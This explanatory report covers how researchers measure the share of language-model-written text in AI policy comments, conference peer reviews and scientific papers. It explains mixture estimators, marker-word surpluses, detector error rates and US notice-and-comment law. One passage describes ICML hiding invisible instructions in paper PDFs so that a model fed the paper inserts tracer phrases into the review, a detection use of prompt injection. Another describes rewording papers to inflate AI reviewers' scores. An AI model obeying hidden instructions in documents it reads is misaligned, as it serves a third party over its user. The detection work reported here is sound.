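# Measuring how much of the AI policy debate is written by language models

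## What counts as machine-written policy input, and how a share is measured

Governments deciding how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) read comments they invite from the public on proposed rules, along with research papers, newspaper columns and other governments' reports. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to have a language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) write or edit such documents. An official with several thousand comments to read, or a citizen following the debate in the press, therefore has reason to ask how much of the text a language model wrote.

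No single percentage can describe how much of the AI policy debate is written by language models, because the debate takes place in several kinds of text with different authors, rules and readers. Scientists write papers, and other scientists review them. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main AI research conferences, lets both groups use a language model if they disclose it and take responsibility for the output, a policy that ICLR (2025) restated after complaints about machine-written reviews. Columnists write for an editor and the public. Civil servants draft official documents under their own institution's rules. Almost anyone may comment on a proposed US regulation.

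Even on the open web, the share varies by type of site. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The figure was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, and it was much lower on .gov addresses than on .com ones. The 24% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for the messages a regulator receives.

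### Degrees of involvement

A hospital nurse who wants to comment on a proposed rule about diagnostic AI might write her comment in Spanish and have a model translate it, or write it in English and have the model correct the grammar. She might type six rough notes about a system that missed a patient's sepsis and have the model turn them into two pages. She might type one line asking for a comment in support of the rule and submit whatever the model writes. A lobbying firm that has never met her might have a model write 5,000 comments and submit them under the names of real nurses, including hers.

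A one-line prompt is enough to produce a presentable public comment. *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023) describes asking ChatGPT in January 2023 to object to a Department of Labor proposal on independent contractors. ChatGPT wrote a plausible letter in the voice of a concerned member of the public and then, on request, an equally plausible letter in favour of the proposal.

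AI-generated text is text whose wording a language model mostly produced. AI-assisted text is text that a person drafted and a model edited, translated, shortened or partly wrote. The nurse's translated and corrected comments are AI-assisted, and the one-line comment is AI-generated. The comment from notes also counts as AI-generated because its wording is the model's, although every fact in it is hers. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, uses a different test. Its recommendations, *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), define a computer-generated comment as one whose "substantive content" came from software. By that definition, the comment from notes is the nurse's own. Detection programs analyze wording, so they would tend to classify it as AI-generated.

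The lobbying firm's comments may read exactly like the nurse's one-line comment. They differ in who sent them, which no analysis of the wording can reveal. ACUS therefore distinguishes falsely attributed comments from computer-generated ones, and both from mass comments, which many real people may send in identical form.

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) places machine edits on a continuous scale by how much they change the text. A model told to "Fix any mistakes" changes only spelling and grammar, while one told to "Make it more descriptive" keeps the writer's ideas but rewrites most of the sentences. Thai and colleagues argue that after a full paraphrase, it makes no sense to assign each word to the person or the machine. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) instead uses four classes based on who created the text and who edited it. These distinctions matter because most writing requests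 are for edits. Thai and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the writing requests were for changes to the user's own text.

The measured share can therefore more than double depending on how much AI involvement is counted. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) analysed some 70,000 peer reviews for the 2026 conference and classified 21% as fully AI-generated, but found some AI involvement in more than half. (Emi works for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector and so has an interest in the problem looking large, but the gap between the two numbers does not depend on that.) Research papers show an odder pattern. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a detector for mathematical text, judged up to 31.1% of the passages in a month's papers on the preprint server arXiv to be AI-generated and never more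 than 1.1% to be AI-polished. This is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI figure. Perhaps scientists who use a model let it rewrite so heavily that the result looks generated, or perhaps the detector classifies lightly polished text as human.

Some detectors make the opposite error and label text as AI-written even when a model has only polished it. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), the commercial detector Originality.AI labelled 88% of a set of human-written articles as AI after two language models, Mistral and Gemma-3, had lightly polished them. A share measured with such a tool would count a nurse who used a model to fix her grammar the same as one who had a model write her whole submission.

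### Four kinds of evidence

The oldest approach counts marker words, which language models use far more often than people do. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" is 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times, though the paper's 14 broader measures of style miss these patterns. A researcher can track such words across a collection year by year and attribute any rise beyond the earlier trend to language models. The method is easy to run on millions of texts, but writers can learn which words are markers and avoid them. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, recounts that several of the best-known marker words stopped spreading in spring 2024, just as researchers publicised them.

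Corpus-level estimates use the whole vocabulary instead of a short list of words. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes the steps for peer reviews. The researchers generated machine-written reviews by giving a language model the instructions that human reviewers receive, and they used older reviews as the human-written set. They measured how often words occur in each set, then calculated which mix of the two would best reproduce the word frequencies in a new set of reviews. If a mix of 15% machine-written and 85% human-written text fits best, the estimate is 15%. They also tested the method on collections they had mixed in known proportions. The estimate describes the whole collection and does not label individual texts, so it cannot expose or wrongly accuse any particular writer.

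A document classifier labels individual texts or passages. Its developers train it on many examples of human and machine writing until it can tell them apart. Pangram is the most used in studies of this kind. Because each text gets a label, a researcher can check whether companies' comments contain more AI-generated text than individuals' comments do. A corpus-level estimate can answer that only if the researcher splits the collection beforehand. Many classifiers, however, can only label a text as either human or AI. When Thai and colleagues ran Pangram's yes-or-no model on texts with increasing amounts of AI polish, its scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Scores from their own EditLens model rose with the amount of polish.

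Direct traces can identify machine-written text without statistics. An author may admit to using a model, leave in a phrase such as "As an AI language model", or cite a reference that the model invented. This evidence can settle an individual case, but it misses nearly all others. Gray reports that fewer than 500 papers in two large databases acknowledged the use of generative AI in 2023. In surveys up to that September, perhaps 25 to 30% of researchers reported having used it for manuscripts. Direct traces therefore give only a very low minimum for the true share.

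### Errors, with a worked count

Prevalence is the share of texts in a collection that are AI-generated or AI-assisted, and a prevalence figure is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which of the two it includes. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that a classifier correctly labels as AI. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as AI.

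Suppose an agency receives 1,000 comments and language models wrote 200 of them, a prevalence of 20%. The agency runs a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Labelled AI | Labelled human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Human-written | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Total | 188 | 812 | 1,000 |

The classifier's estimate of 18.8% is close to the true share, partly because the human comments it wrongly flags offset some of the machine-written ones it misses. If models had written only 20 of the 1,000 comments, the same classifier would catch 18 of them and also flag about 10 of the 980 human ones. Its estimate would be 2.8% when the true share is 2%, and more than a third of the comments it flagged would be human-written. Researchers who know both error rates can correct the total, but the correction does not show which of the flagged comments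 people wrote.

The false positive rate is the easier of the two to measure, since any text from before ChatGPT is almost certainly human. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates it on papers from 2020 to 2022. Emi ran EditLens on conference reviews from 2022 and found that it mistook about 1 in 1,000 for lightly edited text and none for fully AI-generated text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a study from outside the company, tested Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled them "AI". When the researchers also counted the label "mixed" as AI use, errors rose sharply for Pangram, and for GPTZero they rose about tenfold once the researchers accepted less confident labels as well. Detectors are therefore less accurate when lighter AI involvement is counted, which makes Emi's "more than half" less reliable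 than the 21%.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because nobody has a set of real comments or essays whose authors are known to have used a model. The admissions researchers said they could not meaningfully estimate it for their own essays. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* assumes its detectors miss almost nothing, so its totals are too low if they do miss some. Sensitivity also varies a lot by language. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars, a freely available detector, caught only about 15% of the non-English AI-written texts in a multilingual test set.

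### What a US agency must do with a comment

Federal law gives public comments a standing that newspaper columns lack. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to make a binding rule must normally follow a process called notice and comment. It first publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, then takes written comments from anyone interested, typically for at least 30 days (Carey 2021, *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*). The comments go into the rulemaking's public file, or docket, which for most agencies is on Regulations.gov. The agency reviews them, changes the proposal if it sees reason to, and publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose.

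The agency must also respond to significant comments. Levin writes in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum that for decades judges treated a failure to respond as a sign that the rule itself was arbitrary. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court described responding as a step the Act requires. If an agency doesn't respond, a court may throw out the rule.

An agency can respond to a comment without agreeing with it, and it does not have to decide by the number of comments on each side. *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments*, from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, says the process is "not a vote" and that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters. It is unclear whether the Act requires a human to have written the comment. *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, says the Act requires only that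 the commenter be a "person", whatever drafted the words. ACUS is less sure, and thinks computer-generated comments may raise legal questions because the Act refers to "interested persons". On the Brookings reading, the agency must still answer a sound objection that the nurse got from a one-line prompt.

Agencies can skip notice and comment for good cause, such as an emergency, and have often done so lately. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which agencies issued about 31% of final rules without it from late January to July 2025.

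An agency issues a request for information earlier, to ask for views on a question before it proposes anything. ACUS's *Early Input on Regulatory Alternatives* (2021) lists such requests among the ways to gather ideas at this stage. The agency has no duty to respond to significant comments. Federal bodies have repeatedly requested information about AI. In early 2025, a *Request for Information* from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, invited views on the White House's AI Action Plan. That September, OSTP (2025), the White House science office, asked what regulatory changes would promote AI innovation and adoption. In January 2026, FedScoop reported, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave the public 60 days to comment on the security of AI agents.

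### Why peer reviews and papers belong here

Researchers developed the best measuring methods on peer reviews and scientific papers rather than on policy submissions, because tens of thousands of reviews follow the same instructions in much the same format, are dated, and go back to before ChatGPT. Few collections of public comments are as orderly. Some conferences also post their reviews online, so Emi could analyse a whole year's reviews at once.

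Regulators also depend on research. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found 4,451 citations of research articles in 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal dockets on AI. Of those citations, 41.9% were to preprints, which are posted online without peer review. For the other 58.1%, an official judging whether the work is sound relies in part on reviewers, and at a leading AI conference a language model may have written the review.

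## Peer reviews at AI conferences

When a researcher submits a paper to a large AI conference, three or four other researchers usually each review and score it. An area chair, who is normally more senior, weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection in a short text called a metareview. ICLR posts all of this online, for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so most of what is known about machine-written reviews comes from that conference.

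Later work builds on the estimate in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024). It covers peer reviews from ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2023, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, as well as CoRL 2023, on robot learning, and EMNLP 2023, on language processing. Liang has since applied the same method to other collections, including United Nations press releases, in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*.

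### Building the estimate

Liang and colleagues used about 40,000 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022, all written before ChatGPT's release, as their sample of human writing. They generated the machine-written sample by giving GPT-4 the text of papers and the headings of the review form and having it write reviews. They used the June 2023 version, which was the one available to reviewers that year.

The researchers split the human-written and machine-written text into sentences and calculated the share of sentences containing each adjective t, written p(t) for human sentences and q(t) for machine sentences. They used only adjectives, which gave the steadiest results, and dropped technical terms that authors had listed as keywords. The remaining adjectives separate the two kinds of writing well. In the ICLR 2024 reviews, a sentence was 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous" as before, and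 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable".

These shares give the probability of any particular sentence under each kind of writing. For a sentence x, the probability that a human reviewer would use exactly its set of adjectives is

P(x) = [product of p(t) over the adjectives in x] × [product of 1 − p(t) over the adjectives not in x]

and Q(x) is the same product with q in place of p. The formula treats adjectives as independent of one another. They aren't, since some adjectives tend to turn up together, but without this simplification nobody could compute P and Q from a few tens of thousands of reviews.

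Now suppose that a model wrote an unknown fraction α of the sentences in a new collection. A sentence picked at random comes from a person with probability 1 − α and from a model with probability α, so its overall probability is the mixture (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). For a collection of n sentences, the log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)], summed over i = 1 to n

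Every P(xᵢ) and Q(xᵢ) is known, so α is the only unknown. The maximum likelihood estimate is the α that maximizes L, which is the share that makes the observed sentences most probable.

### The same calculation with one word

Suppose the vocabulary is a single adjective. It occurs in 1% of human-written sentences, 10% of model-written sentences and 2.5% of the sentences in a new collection. If a model wrote a fraction α of the collection, the word should occur in (1 − α) × 1% + α × 10% of its sentences. Setting this equal to 2.5% gives 1 + 9α = 2.5, so α is 1.5/9, or about 17%.

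The log-likelihood leads to the same answer. In a collection of 1,000 sentences, 25 contain the word and 975 do not, so

L(α) = 25 log(0.01 + 0.09α) + 975 log(0.99 − 0.09α)

With natural logarithms, L is −124.9 at α = 0, −116.9 at α = 17% and −127.7 at α = 50%. L peaks where the expected share of sentences containing the word equals the observed share.

An estimate based on one word in 1,000 sentences is imprecise. By chance, the word could have appeared in 20 sentences or in 30, which would have given an α of 11% or 22%. The real calculation uses all the non-technical adjectives, over roughly 700,000 sentences for ICLR 2024 alone, which almost eliminates this chance variation. Liang and colleagues report their ICLR figure to within 0.2 percentage points.

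### Tests on known mixtures, and the first results

To check the method, they used ICLR 2023 reviews written before ChatGPT came out. They mixed these with GPT-4 reviews, varying the GPT-4 share from 0% to 25% in steps of 2.5 points. The method estimated 1.6% when the true share was 0%, 10.5% when it was 10%, and 23.3% when it was 25%, so it slightly overestimated low shares and underestimated high ones. On older NeurIPS and CoRL reviews, which it was not trained on, the largest error was 2.4 points. Two ready-made classifiers did far worse on the same mixtures. One labelled about 99% of the sentences as AI whatever the true share was, and the other labelled almost none.

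Two further tests show what kind of AI use the estimate captures. When the researchers had ChatGPT proofread human reviews from ICLR 2023, the estimate rose only from 1.5% to 2.2%. When they reduced human reviews to bullet points and had a model expand these into full reviews, the estimator counted nearly all of the resulting text as machine-written. So α mostly leaves out grammar fixes but includes reviews in which a person supplied every criticism and a model wrote the sentences. Liang and colleagues say they do not believe many reviewers of that period had ChatGPT write whole reviews.

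| Reviews | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% (2023 conference) | 10.6% (2024 conference) |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% (2022) | 9.1% (2023) |
| CoRL | 2.4% (2022) | 6.5% (2023) |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% (2023) |
| Journals of the Nature group | 1.0% (2022) | 1.6% (2023) |

The Nature figure is within the error the method makes when the true share is zero. As of 2023, then, AI researchers had taken up machine-written reviewing, but it hadn't visibly reached reviewers at biology or chemistry journals. Its use also varied by topic within AI research, with ICLR 2024 estimates of 20.9% for reviews of papers on datasets and benchmarks and 5.0% for reviews of papers on causal reasoning.

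Liang and colleagues also estimated α for different groups of reviews. At ICLR 2024, it was 11.3% for reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline and 8.8% for earlier ones. It was 12.8% for reviews without the string "et al.", a rough sign that the reviewer cited other work, and 6.5% for those with it. Reviews by people who never replied to the authors' response had an α of 13.3%, compared with 3.6% for those who replied four or more times. The estimate was also higher among reviewers who reported low confidence, and among reviews that closely resembled the others on the same paper (13.1%, against 7.2% for less similar reviews).

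These are correlations, though they suggest a hurried reviewer with little to say. Someone who dislikes reviewing may cite little and not reply to anyone, whether or not they use ChatGPT.

### Limits of a single number

An α of 17% does not identify which sentences a model wrote. In the one-word example, people wrote a third of the sentences that contain the telltale adjective, so accusing reviewers because they used that word would be wrong one time in three. α also does not show how the machine text is spread across reviews. An α of 10% could mean that one reviewer in ten pasted in a whole machine-written review or that every reviewer let a model write a tenth of theirs, and a conference would presumably care which.

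The estimate also depends on which model wrote the reference reviews. When Liang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, the share rose from 10.6% to 16.3% for ICLR 2024 and from 16.9% to 24.0% for EMNLP. Part of the gap is a larger overestimate, since the GPT-3.5 version also gave a share of 3.6% for reviews from before ChatGPT. The type of word used matters too. For the same EMNLP reviews, adverbs gave 11.7% and nouns 25.5%. The interval of a few tenths of a point around each estimate covers only sampling error. Under a mathematical bound in their paper, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, but the bound assumes that P and Q are known exactly, which they never are in practice.

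P and Q also change over time. If people picked up the adjective from reading chatbot prose, its rate in human sentences might rise from 1% to 1.5%. The observed 2.5% would then imply a machine share of 12%, but a researcher using the old human reference would still report 17%. If newer models instead used the word in only 5% of their sentences, the true share would be 37.5%, and the old references would again give 17%. Anyone who reuses the method years later therefore has to generate new machine text from the models people are using. The human reference can't be updated as reliably, because nobody can collect a large set of recent reviews and be certain that people wrote them.

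### Later counts

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) later classified individual reviews. They ran the commercial detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024 and counted a review as AI-assisted if GPTZero gave it less than a 50% chance of being wholly human-written. GPTZero also flagged 1.7% of reviews from before ChatGPT, so they subtracted 1.7 points from the share flagged for 2024 and estimated that 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted. They call this a lower bound because they did not correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed. They found that 49.4% of papers received at least one review that GPTZero flagged.

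In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) applied Liang's estimator to individual reviews and classified a review as AI-aided if its α was above 15%. By that test, 26.65% of ICLR 2025 reviews were AI-aided, nearly double the previous year's share, as were about 49% of metareviews. An average review has only about 26 sentences, so α is far noisier for a single review than for a whole conference. The metareview result is still striking because area chairs are mostly senior people and each paper has only one.

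The ICLR 2026 count began after Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University received reviews that seemed oddly wordy and offered a reward on social media to anyone who would scan the conference for AI text. Pangram Labs ran the scan, which produced Emi's figure of 21% fully AI-generated reviews. That is 15,899 reviews out of the total of 75,800 given in Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, which summarises a news report in *Nature*.

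| Conference | Measured by | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | Liang and colleagues | sentences that a model wrote or largely rewrote | 10.6% |
| ICLR 2024 | Latona and colleagues | reviews with probable AI involvement | at least 15.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | Sharma and colleagues | reviews with an α above 15% | 26.65% |
| ICLR 2026 | Emi | reviews that a model wrote in full | 21% |
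| ICLR 2026 | Emi | reviews with any AI involvement | over half |

The table can't be read as a growth curve because each row counts something different. The most reliable evidence of growth is within Sharma and colleagues' series, where the method stays fixed. The way reviewers use language models also seems to have changed. In 2024 Liang and colleagues doubted that reviews written entirely by machine were common, and two years later Pangram found nearly 16,000 of them at one conference.

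### Rules, and how ICML enforced them

Conferences have different rules on how reviewers may use language models. According to Emi's summary, ICLR 2026 let reviewers use a model for spelling and grammar, but having one write the entire review was a possible breach of the code of ethics, both because the reviewer would be passing off another opinion as their own and because the paper is confidential. After the Pangram count became public, the organisers warned reviewers that careless use resulting in false claims or invented references could lead to the rejection of their own papers, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's blog post. This penalty depends on the review's content, so ICLR mostly avoids having to prove who wrote it, which is harder.

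The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned the use of language models in reviewing in 2025. For 2026 it surveyed its reviewers, found them divided, and adopted two rules. Under the conservative rule, reviewers could not use a language model at any stage, apart from incidental use such as in search engines and grammar checkers. Under the permissive rule, they could use one to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, outline or write the review, or think up questions for the authors. One aim, according to ICML's *LLM Policy*, was to respect authors who do not want their papers fed to a model. For 29.4% of main-track papers, the authors insisted on the conservative rule. Only 16.2% of reviewers preferred it, while a third preferred the permissive rule and half had no preference.

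The organisers then tested whether reviewers kept to the ban, as *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes. They made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, to include both phrases in the review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and pasted the answer into the review form, the phrases usually appeared in the review. In trials before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A person read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

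The check caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to use no language model. ICML deleted those reviews and removed from the pool the 51 people who had more than half of their reviews caught. It also rejected, without further review, 497 papers by 398 "reciprocal" reviewers, who have to review because they have submitted papers. The other 108 reviewers lost no papers because they were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a reviewer who breaks the rule on language models can have all their submissions rejected, whatever their merit, so co-authors who did nothing wrong may lose their paper too.

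Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one false flag among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000. No text classifier comes close to that. A detector that wrongly flagged one human review in a thousand would produce about 53 false flags among the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the conservative rule. The trade-off is that the check misses most offenders. It catches only people who paste in a model's output more or less unread, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

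*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied the same conference, and its results show how much the hidden phrases missed. They turned up in about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, which is a lower bound on violations. In an anonymous survey after the review process had ended, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model. The survey drew 1,311 of nearly 18,000 reviewers and excluded those ICML had caught, so the true rate could well be higher. Pangram, run on a sample, classified only about half of the reviews on conservative-rule papers as human-written. That result probably overstates how many reviews broke the rule, because the ban allowed grammar checkers and many of these now rewrite text with a language model. Perhaps a quarter to a half of reviewers broke the rule, though nobody has a good way of narrowing that range.

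Reviewers under the permissive rule were only slightly better at following it, and 36.5% of them admitted to at least one forbidden use. Many rule-breakers blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed. Among reviewers who used a model, the most common purposes were polishing their own text (73.8%) and understanding the paper (66.5%).

### Effects on scores and acceptance

At ICLR 2026, reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores on average. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) cites averages from Pangram's chart of about 4.1 for fully human reviews and 4.4 for fully AI-generated ones. Emi concludes that reviewers are using models to judge papers as well as to write the reviews, since reviewers who only had their own opinions reworded should give the same scores as everyone else. But the gap could also arise because reviewers who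 use models were more lenient to begin with, or because they reviewed different papers.

Comparing reviews of the same paper removes the second worry. Latona and colleagues did this for 3,357 ICLR 2024 submissions that had at least one AI-assisted review and at least two human ones. Scores in the AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. When an AI-assisted and a human review of the same paper had different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher in 53.4% of cases. Sharma and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for 2024 and 2025 combined and found a gap of about 0.24 points for human-written papers.

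They also found that the extra generosity went to weak papers. When a separate human reviewer had given a paper 3 or less, AI-aided reviews scored it 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews did. For good papers the difference vanished. This also explains why AI-aided reviews had seemed to favour AI-aided papers. More of those papers were weak, and AI-aided reviews are kinder to weak papers whoever wrote them. Within the same paper, the remaining difference was small and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

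Latona and colleagues tested whether a score difference of a fraction of a point changes acceptance decisions. They paired each of 2,580 papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper on a similar topic that had none. Both papers had the same number of reviews, and the second paper's scores included all the human scores of the first. For example, if one paper had a 6 and a 5 from people and an 8 from an AI-assisted reviewer, its partner might have a 6, a 5 and a 7, all from people. Papers with the AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, with average human scores between 5 and 6, the gain was 4.9 points over a 73.6% acceptance rate. The matching is careful, but it cannot rule out that reviewers who use models are simply more lenient.

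Only a randomised experiment can isolate the effect of allowing AI in peer review, and ICML 2026 ran one. Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule and moved a random tenth of them to the conservative rule, which banned AI. ICML accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale of 1 to 6. The researchers also randomly assigned reviewers who had no preference between the rules, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. On the 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points. The only consistent effect was that reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer where AI was allowed. Area chairs rated reviews under the permissive rule slightly better, but the comparison of randomised reviewers showed no such difference.

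This is the best-designed study of the question so far, but it is easy to read too much into it. The researchers randomised the rule rather than AI use itself, and many reviewers ignored the rule. Among the randomised reviewers, Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive rule, so the rule changed AI involvement in only about 13 reviews out of 100. The 95% confidence interval for the score difference runs up to 0.071 points. If the rule affects scores only through AI involvement, the data are therefore consistent with AI involvement raising a review's score by more than half a point (0.071 divided by 0.128). The larger comparison of papers lowers that upper limit to roughly a quarter of a point. The gap that Latona and colleagues found, 0.14 points on a longer scale, is well below it. The experiment does establish that a conference shouldn't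 expect a ban of this kind to change which papers it accepts.

Leaving the judgement entirely to a model has much larger effects. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers from 2025 on its own, and it gave almost every ICLR paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. Its scores for human-written ICLR papers averaged 1.6 points above those of the human reviewers, several times the gap for AI-aided reviews in real use. Reviewers who work with a model evidently overrule it often, and area chairs seem to as well. Given the reviews of 230 ICLR papers and asked for a decision, GPT-4o accepted 19.1%, whereas the real area chairs had accepted 46.5%. Real metareviews with AI involvement leaned, if anything, towards acceptance, with odds about 24% higher at the same review scores.

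Newer models still score papers higher than human reviewers do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports average scores of 7.3 from a GPT model and 6.1 from Claude, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. The AI scores correlated much more strongly with one another (0.49) than with the human scores (0.15). Human scores also predicted the final decisions better, though this may be partly because area chairs see those scores when they decide.

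A model's comments can still be useful to an author. AAAI, another large AI conference, had a model openly review the papers for its 2026 edition, at a cost of less than a dollar each. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents to an optional survey, which drew 5,834 responses, preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. They also complained that the model misread some equations and tables, wrote too much and struggled to tell serious flaws from minor ones. Labelling AI reviews removes the deception, but there is still a risk that authors will write to please the model. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* describes a program that reworded papers for about 25 cents each. The AI reviewers' scores went up, although the science in the papers had not improved.

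## Scientific papers

Liang and colleagues needed a sample of machine-written text to study peer reviews. Such a sample is harder to produce for scientific papers, since an author might ask a model for a translation, a tighter abstract or a whole introduction. Two teams applied mixture estimates of this kind to computer-science abstracts from early 2024 and got 18% and 35%. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later extended the approach to 1.1 million papers.

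Excess-word counting compares how often words occur in papers now with how often they would probably have occurred without ChatGPT. It needs no sample of machine-written text.

### Counting the surplus

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted the method used to estimate excess deaths in the Covid pandemic, which compares actual deaths with the number predicted from earlier years. They calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word, using 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. To predict a word's share for 2024, they took its 2022 share and added twice its rise from 2021 to 2022. If the word had been declining, they assumed it would stay at its 2022 level, which keeps the excess of actual over predicted use small.

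A word's surplus is the observed share of abstracts containing it minus the predicted share. In 2024 the surplus was 5.2 percentage points for "potential" and 3.7 for "crucial". Rare words can't have a large surplus, so the researchers also looked at the ratio of observed to predicted share for those words. "Delves" was 28 times as common as predicted.

Word use changes every year, so the researchers ran the same calculation on earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a surplus above one point. During the pandemic, 190 words passed the researchers' thresholds in 2021, compared with 454 in 2024. Almost all the pandemic words were about subject matter ("remdesivir", "respiratory"), while almost all the 2024 words were about style, and two-thirds of the style words were verbs. The researchers sorted words into the two kinds without knowing which year each came from.

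### Why the surplus is a minimum

Suppose that, based on its frequency before ChatGPT, a word would be expected to appear in 1% of this year's abstracts, but it appears in 14%. Out of 1,000 abstracts, that is 140 instead of 10. If language models account for the extra 130, they were used on at least 13% of the abstracts.

The true share is higher than the surplus unless models use the word every time. If they put it into half of the abstracts they work on, a surplus of 13 points means they worked on about 265 of every 1,000 abstracts. If they put it into one in five, they worked on about 684. Nobody knows the rate because nobody knows which papers a model worked on, so the subtraction gives only a minimum.

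Counting papers that contain any word from a list gives a higher minimum estimate than counting a single word, since a model that skipped "crucial" may have used "notably". Use of the word "potential" alone implies that models wrote or edited at least 5.2% of the 2024 abstracts. Kobak and colleagues got 13.6% from a list of 291 rarer style words, and 13.4% from a separate list of ten common ones such as "additionally" and "insights". They published the average, 13.5%, as their minimum, which amounts to at least 200,000 papers a year.

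A word list can also be too long. If 99% of abstracts would have contained at least one of its words without language models, the surplus can't exceed one percentage point, however many authors use a model.

Gray calculated a floor for research in every field, using the full text of journal articles in a database called Dimensions. Gray made a generous prediction for each word by assuming that its fastest yearly growth between 2017 and 2022 continued for two more years. Use of "additionally" had never grown by more than 9% in a year before 2023, but it grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The highest floor came from articles containing at least two of eight words, among them "crucial", "pivotal" and "noteworthy". The prediction for 2024 was about 849,000 such articles, but there were 1.58 million, a surplus equal to 12.2% of the year's articles. From this and other studies, Gray concludes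 that models probably had a part in more than 10% of articles. The words "red", "blue" and "yellow" had a surplus of only 0.6%, so the rise isn't just the database indexing more full text.

### From a floor to an estimate

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, tried to get from a minimum to the actual share. Let h be the share of papers that would contain a listed word without language models, o the share that do contain one, m the share among papers a model touched, and β the share of papers a model touched. Then

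o = (1 − β)h + βm, which gives β = (o − h)/(m − h)

Only m is unknown, and it can't be more than 1. Setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible β:

β ≥ (o − h)/(1 − h)

A model can't add a word to an abstract that already has it, so the surplus should be divided by the share of abstracts expected not to contain the word. The researchers expected "these" in 33% of abstracts from December 2025 and found it in 50%. The surplus is 17 percentage points, and dividing it by the other 67% gives 25%. The adjustment matters much less for rare words. If a word is expected in 1% of abstracts, a surplus of 13 points becomes 13/99, or 13.1%.

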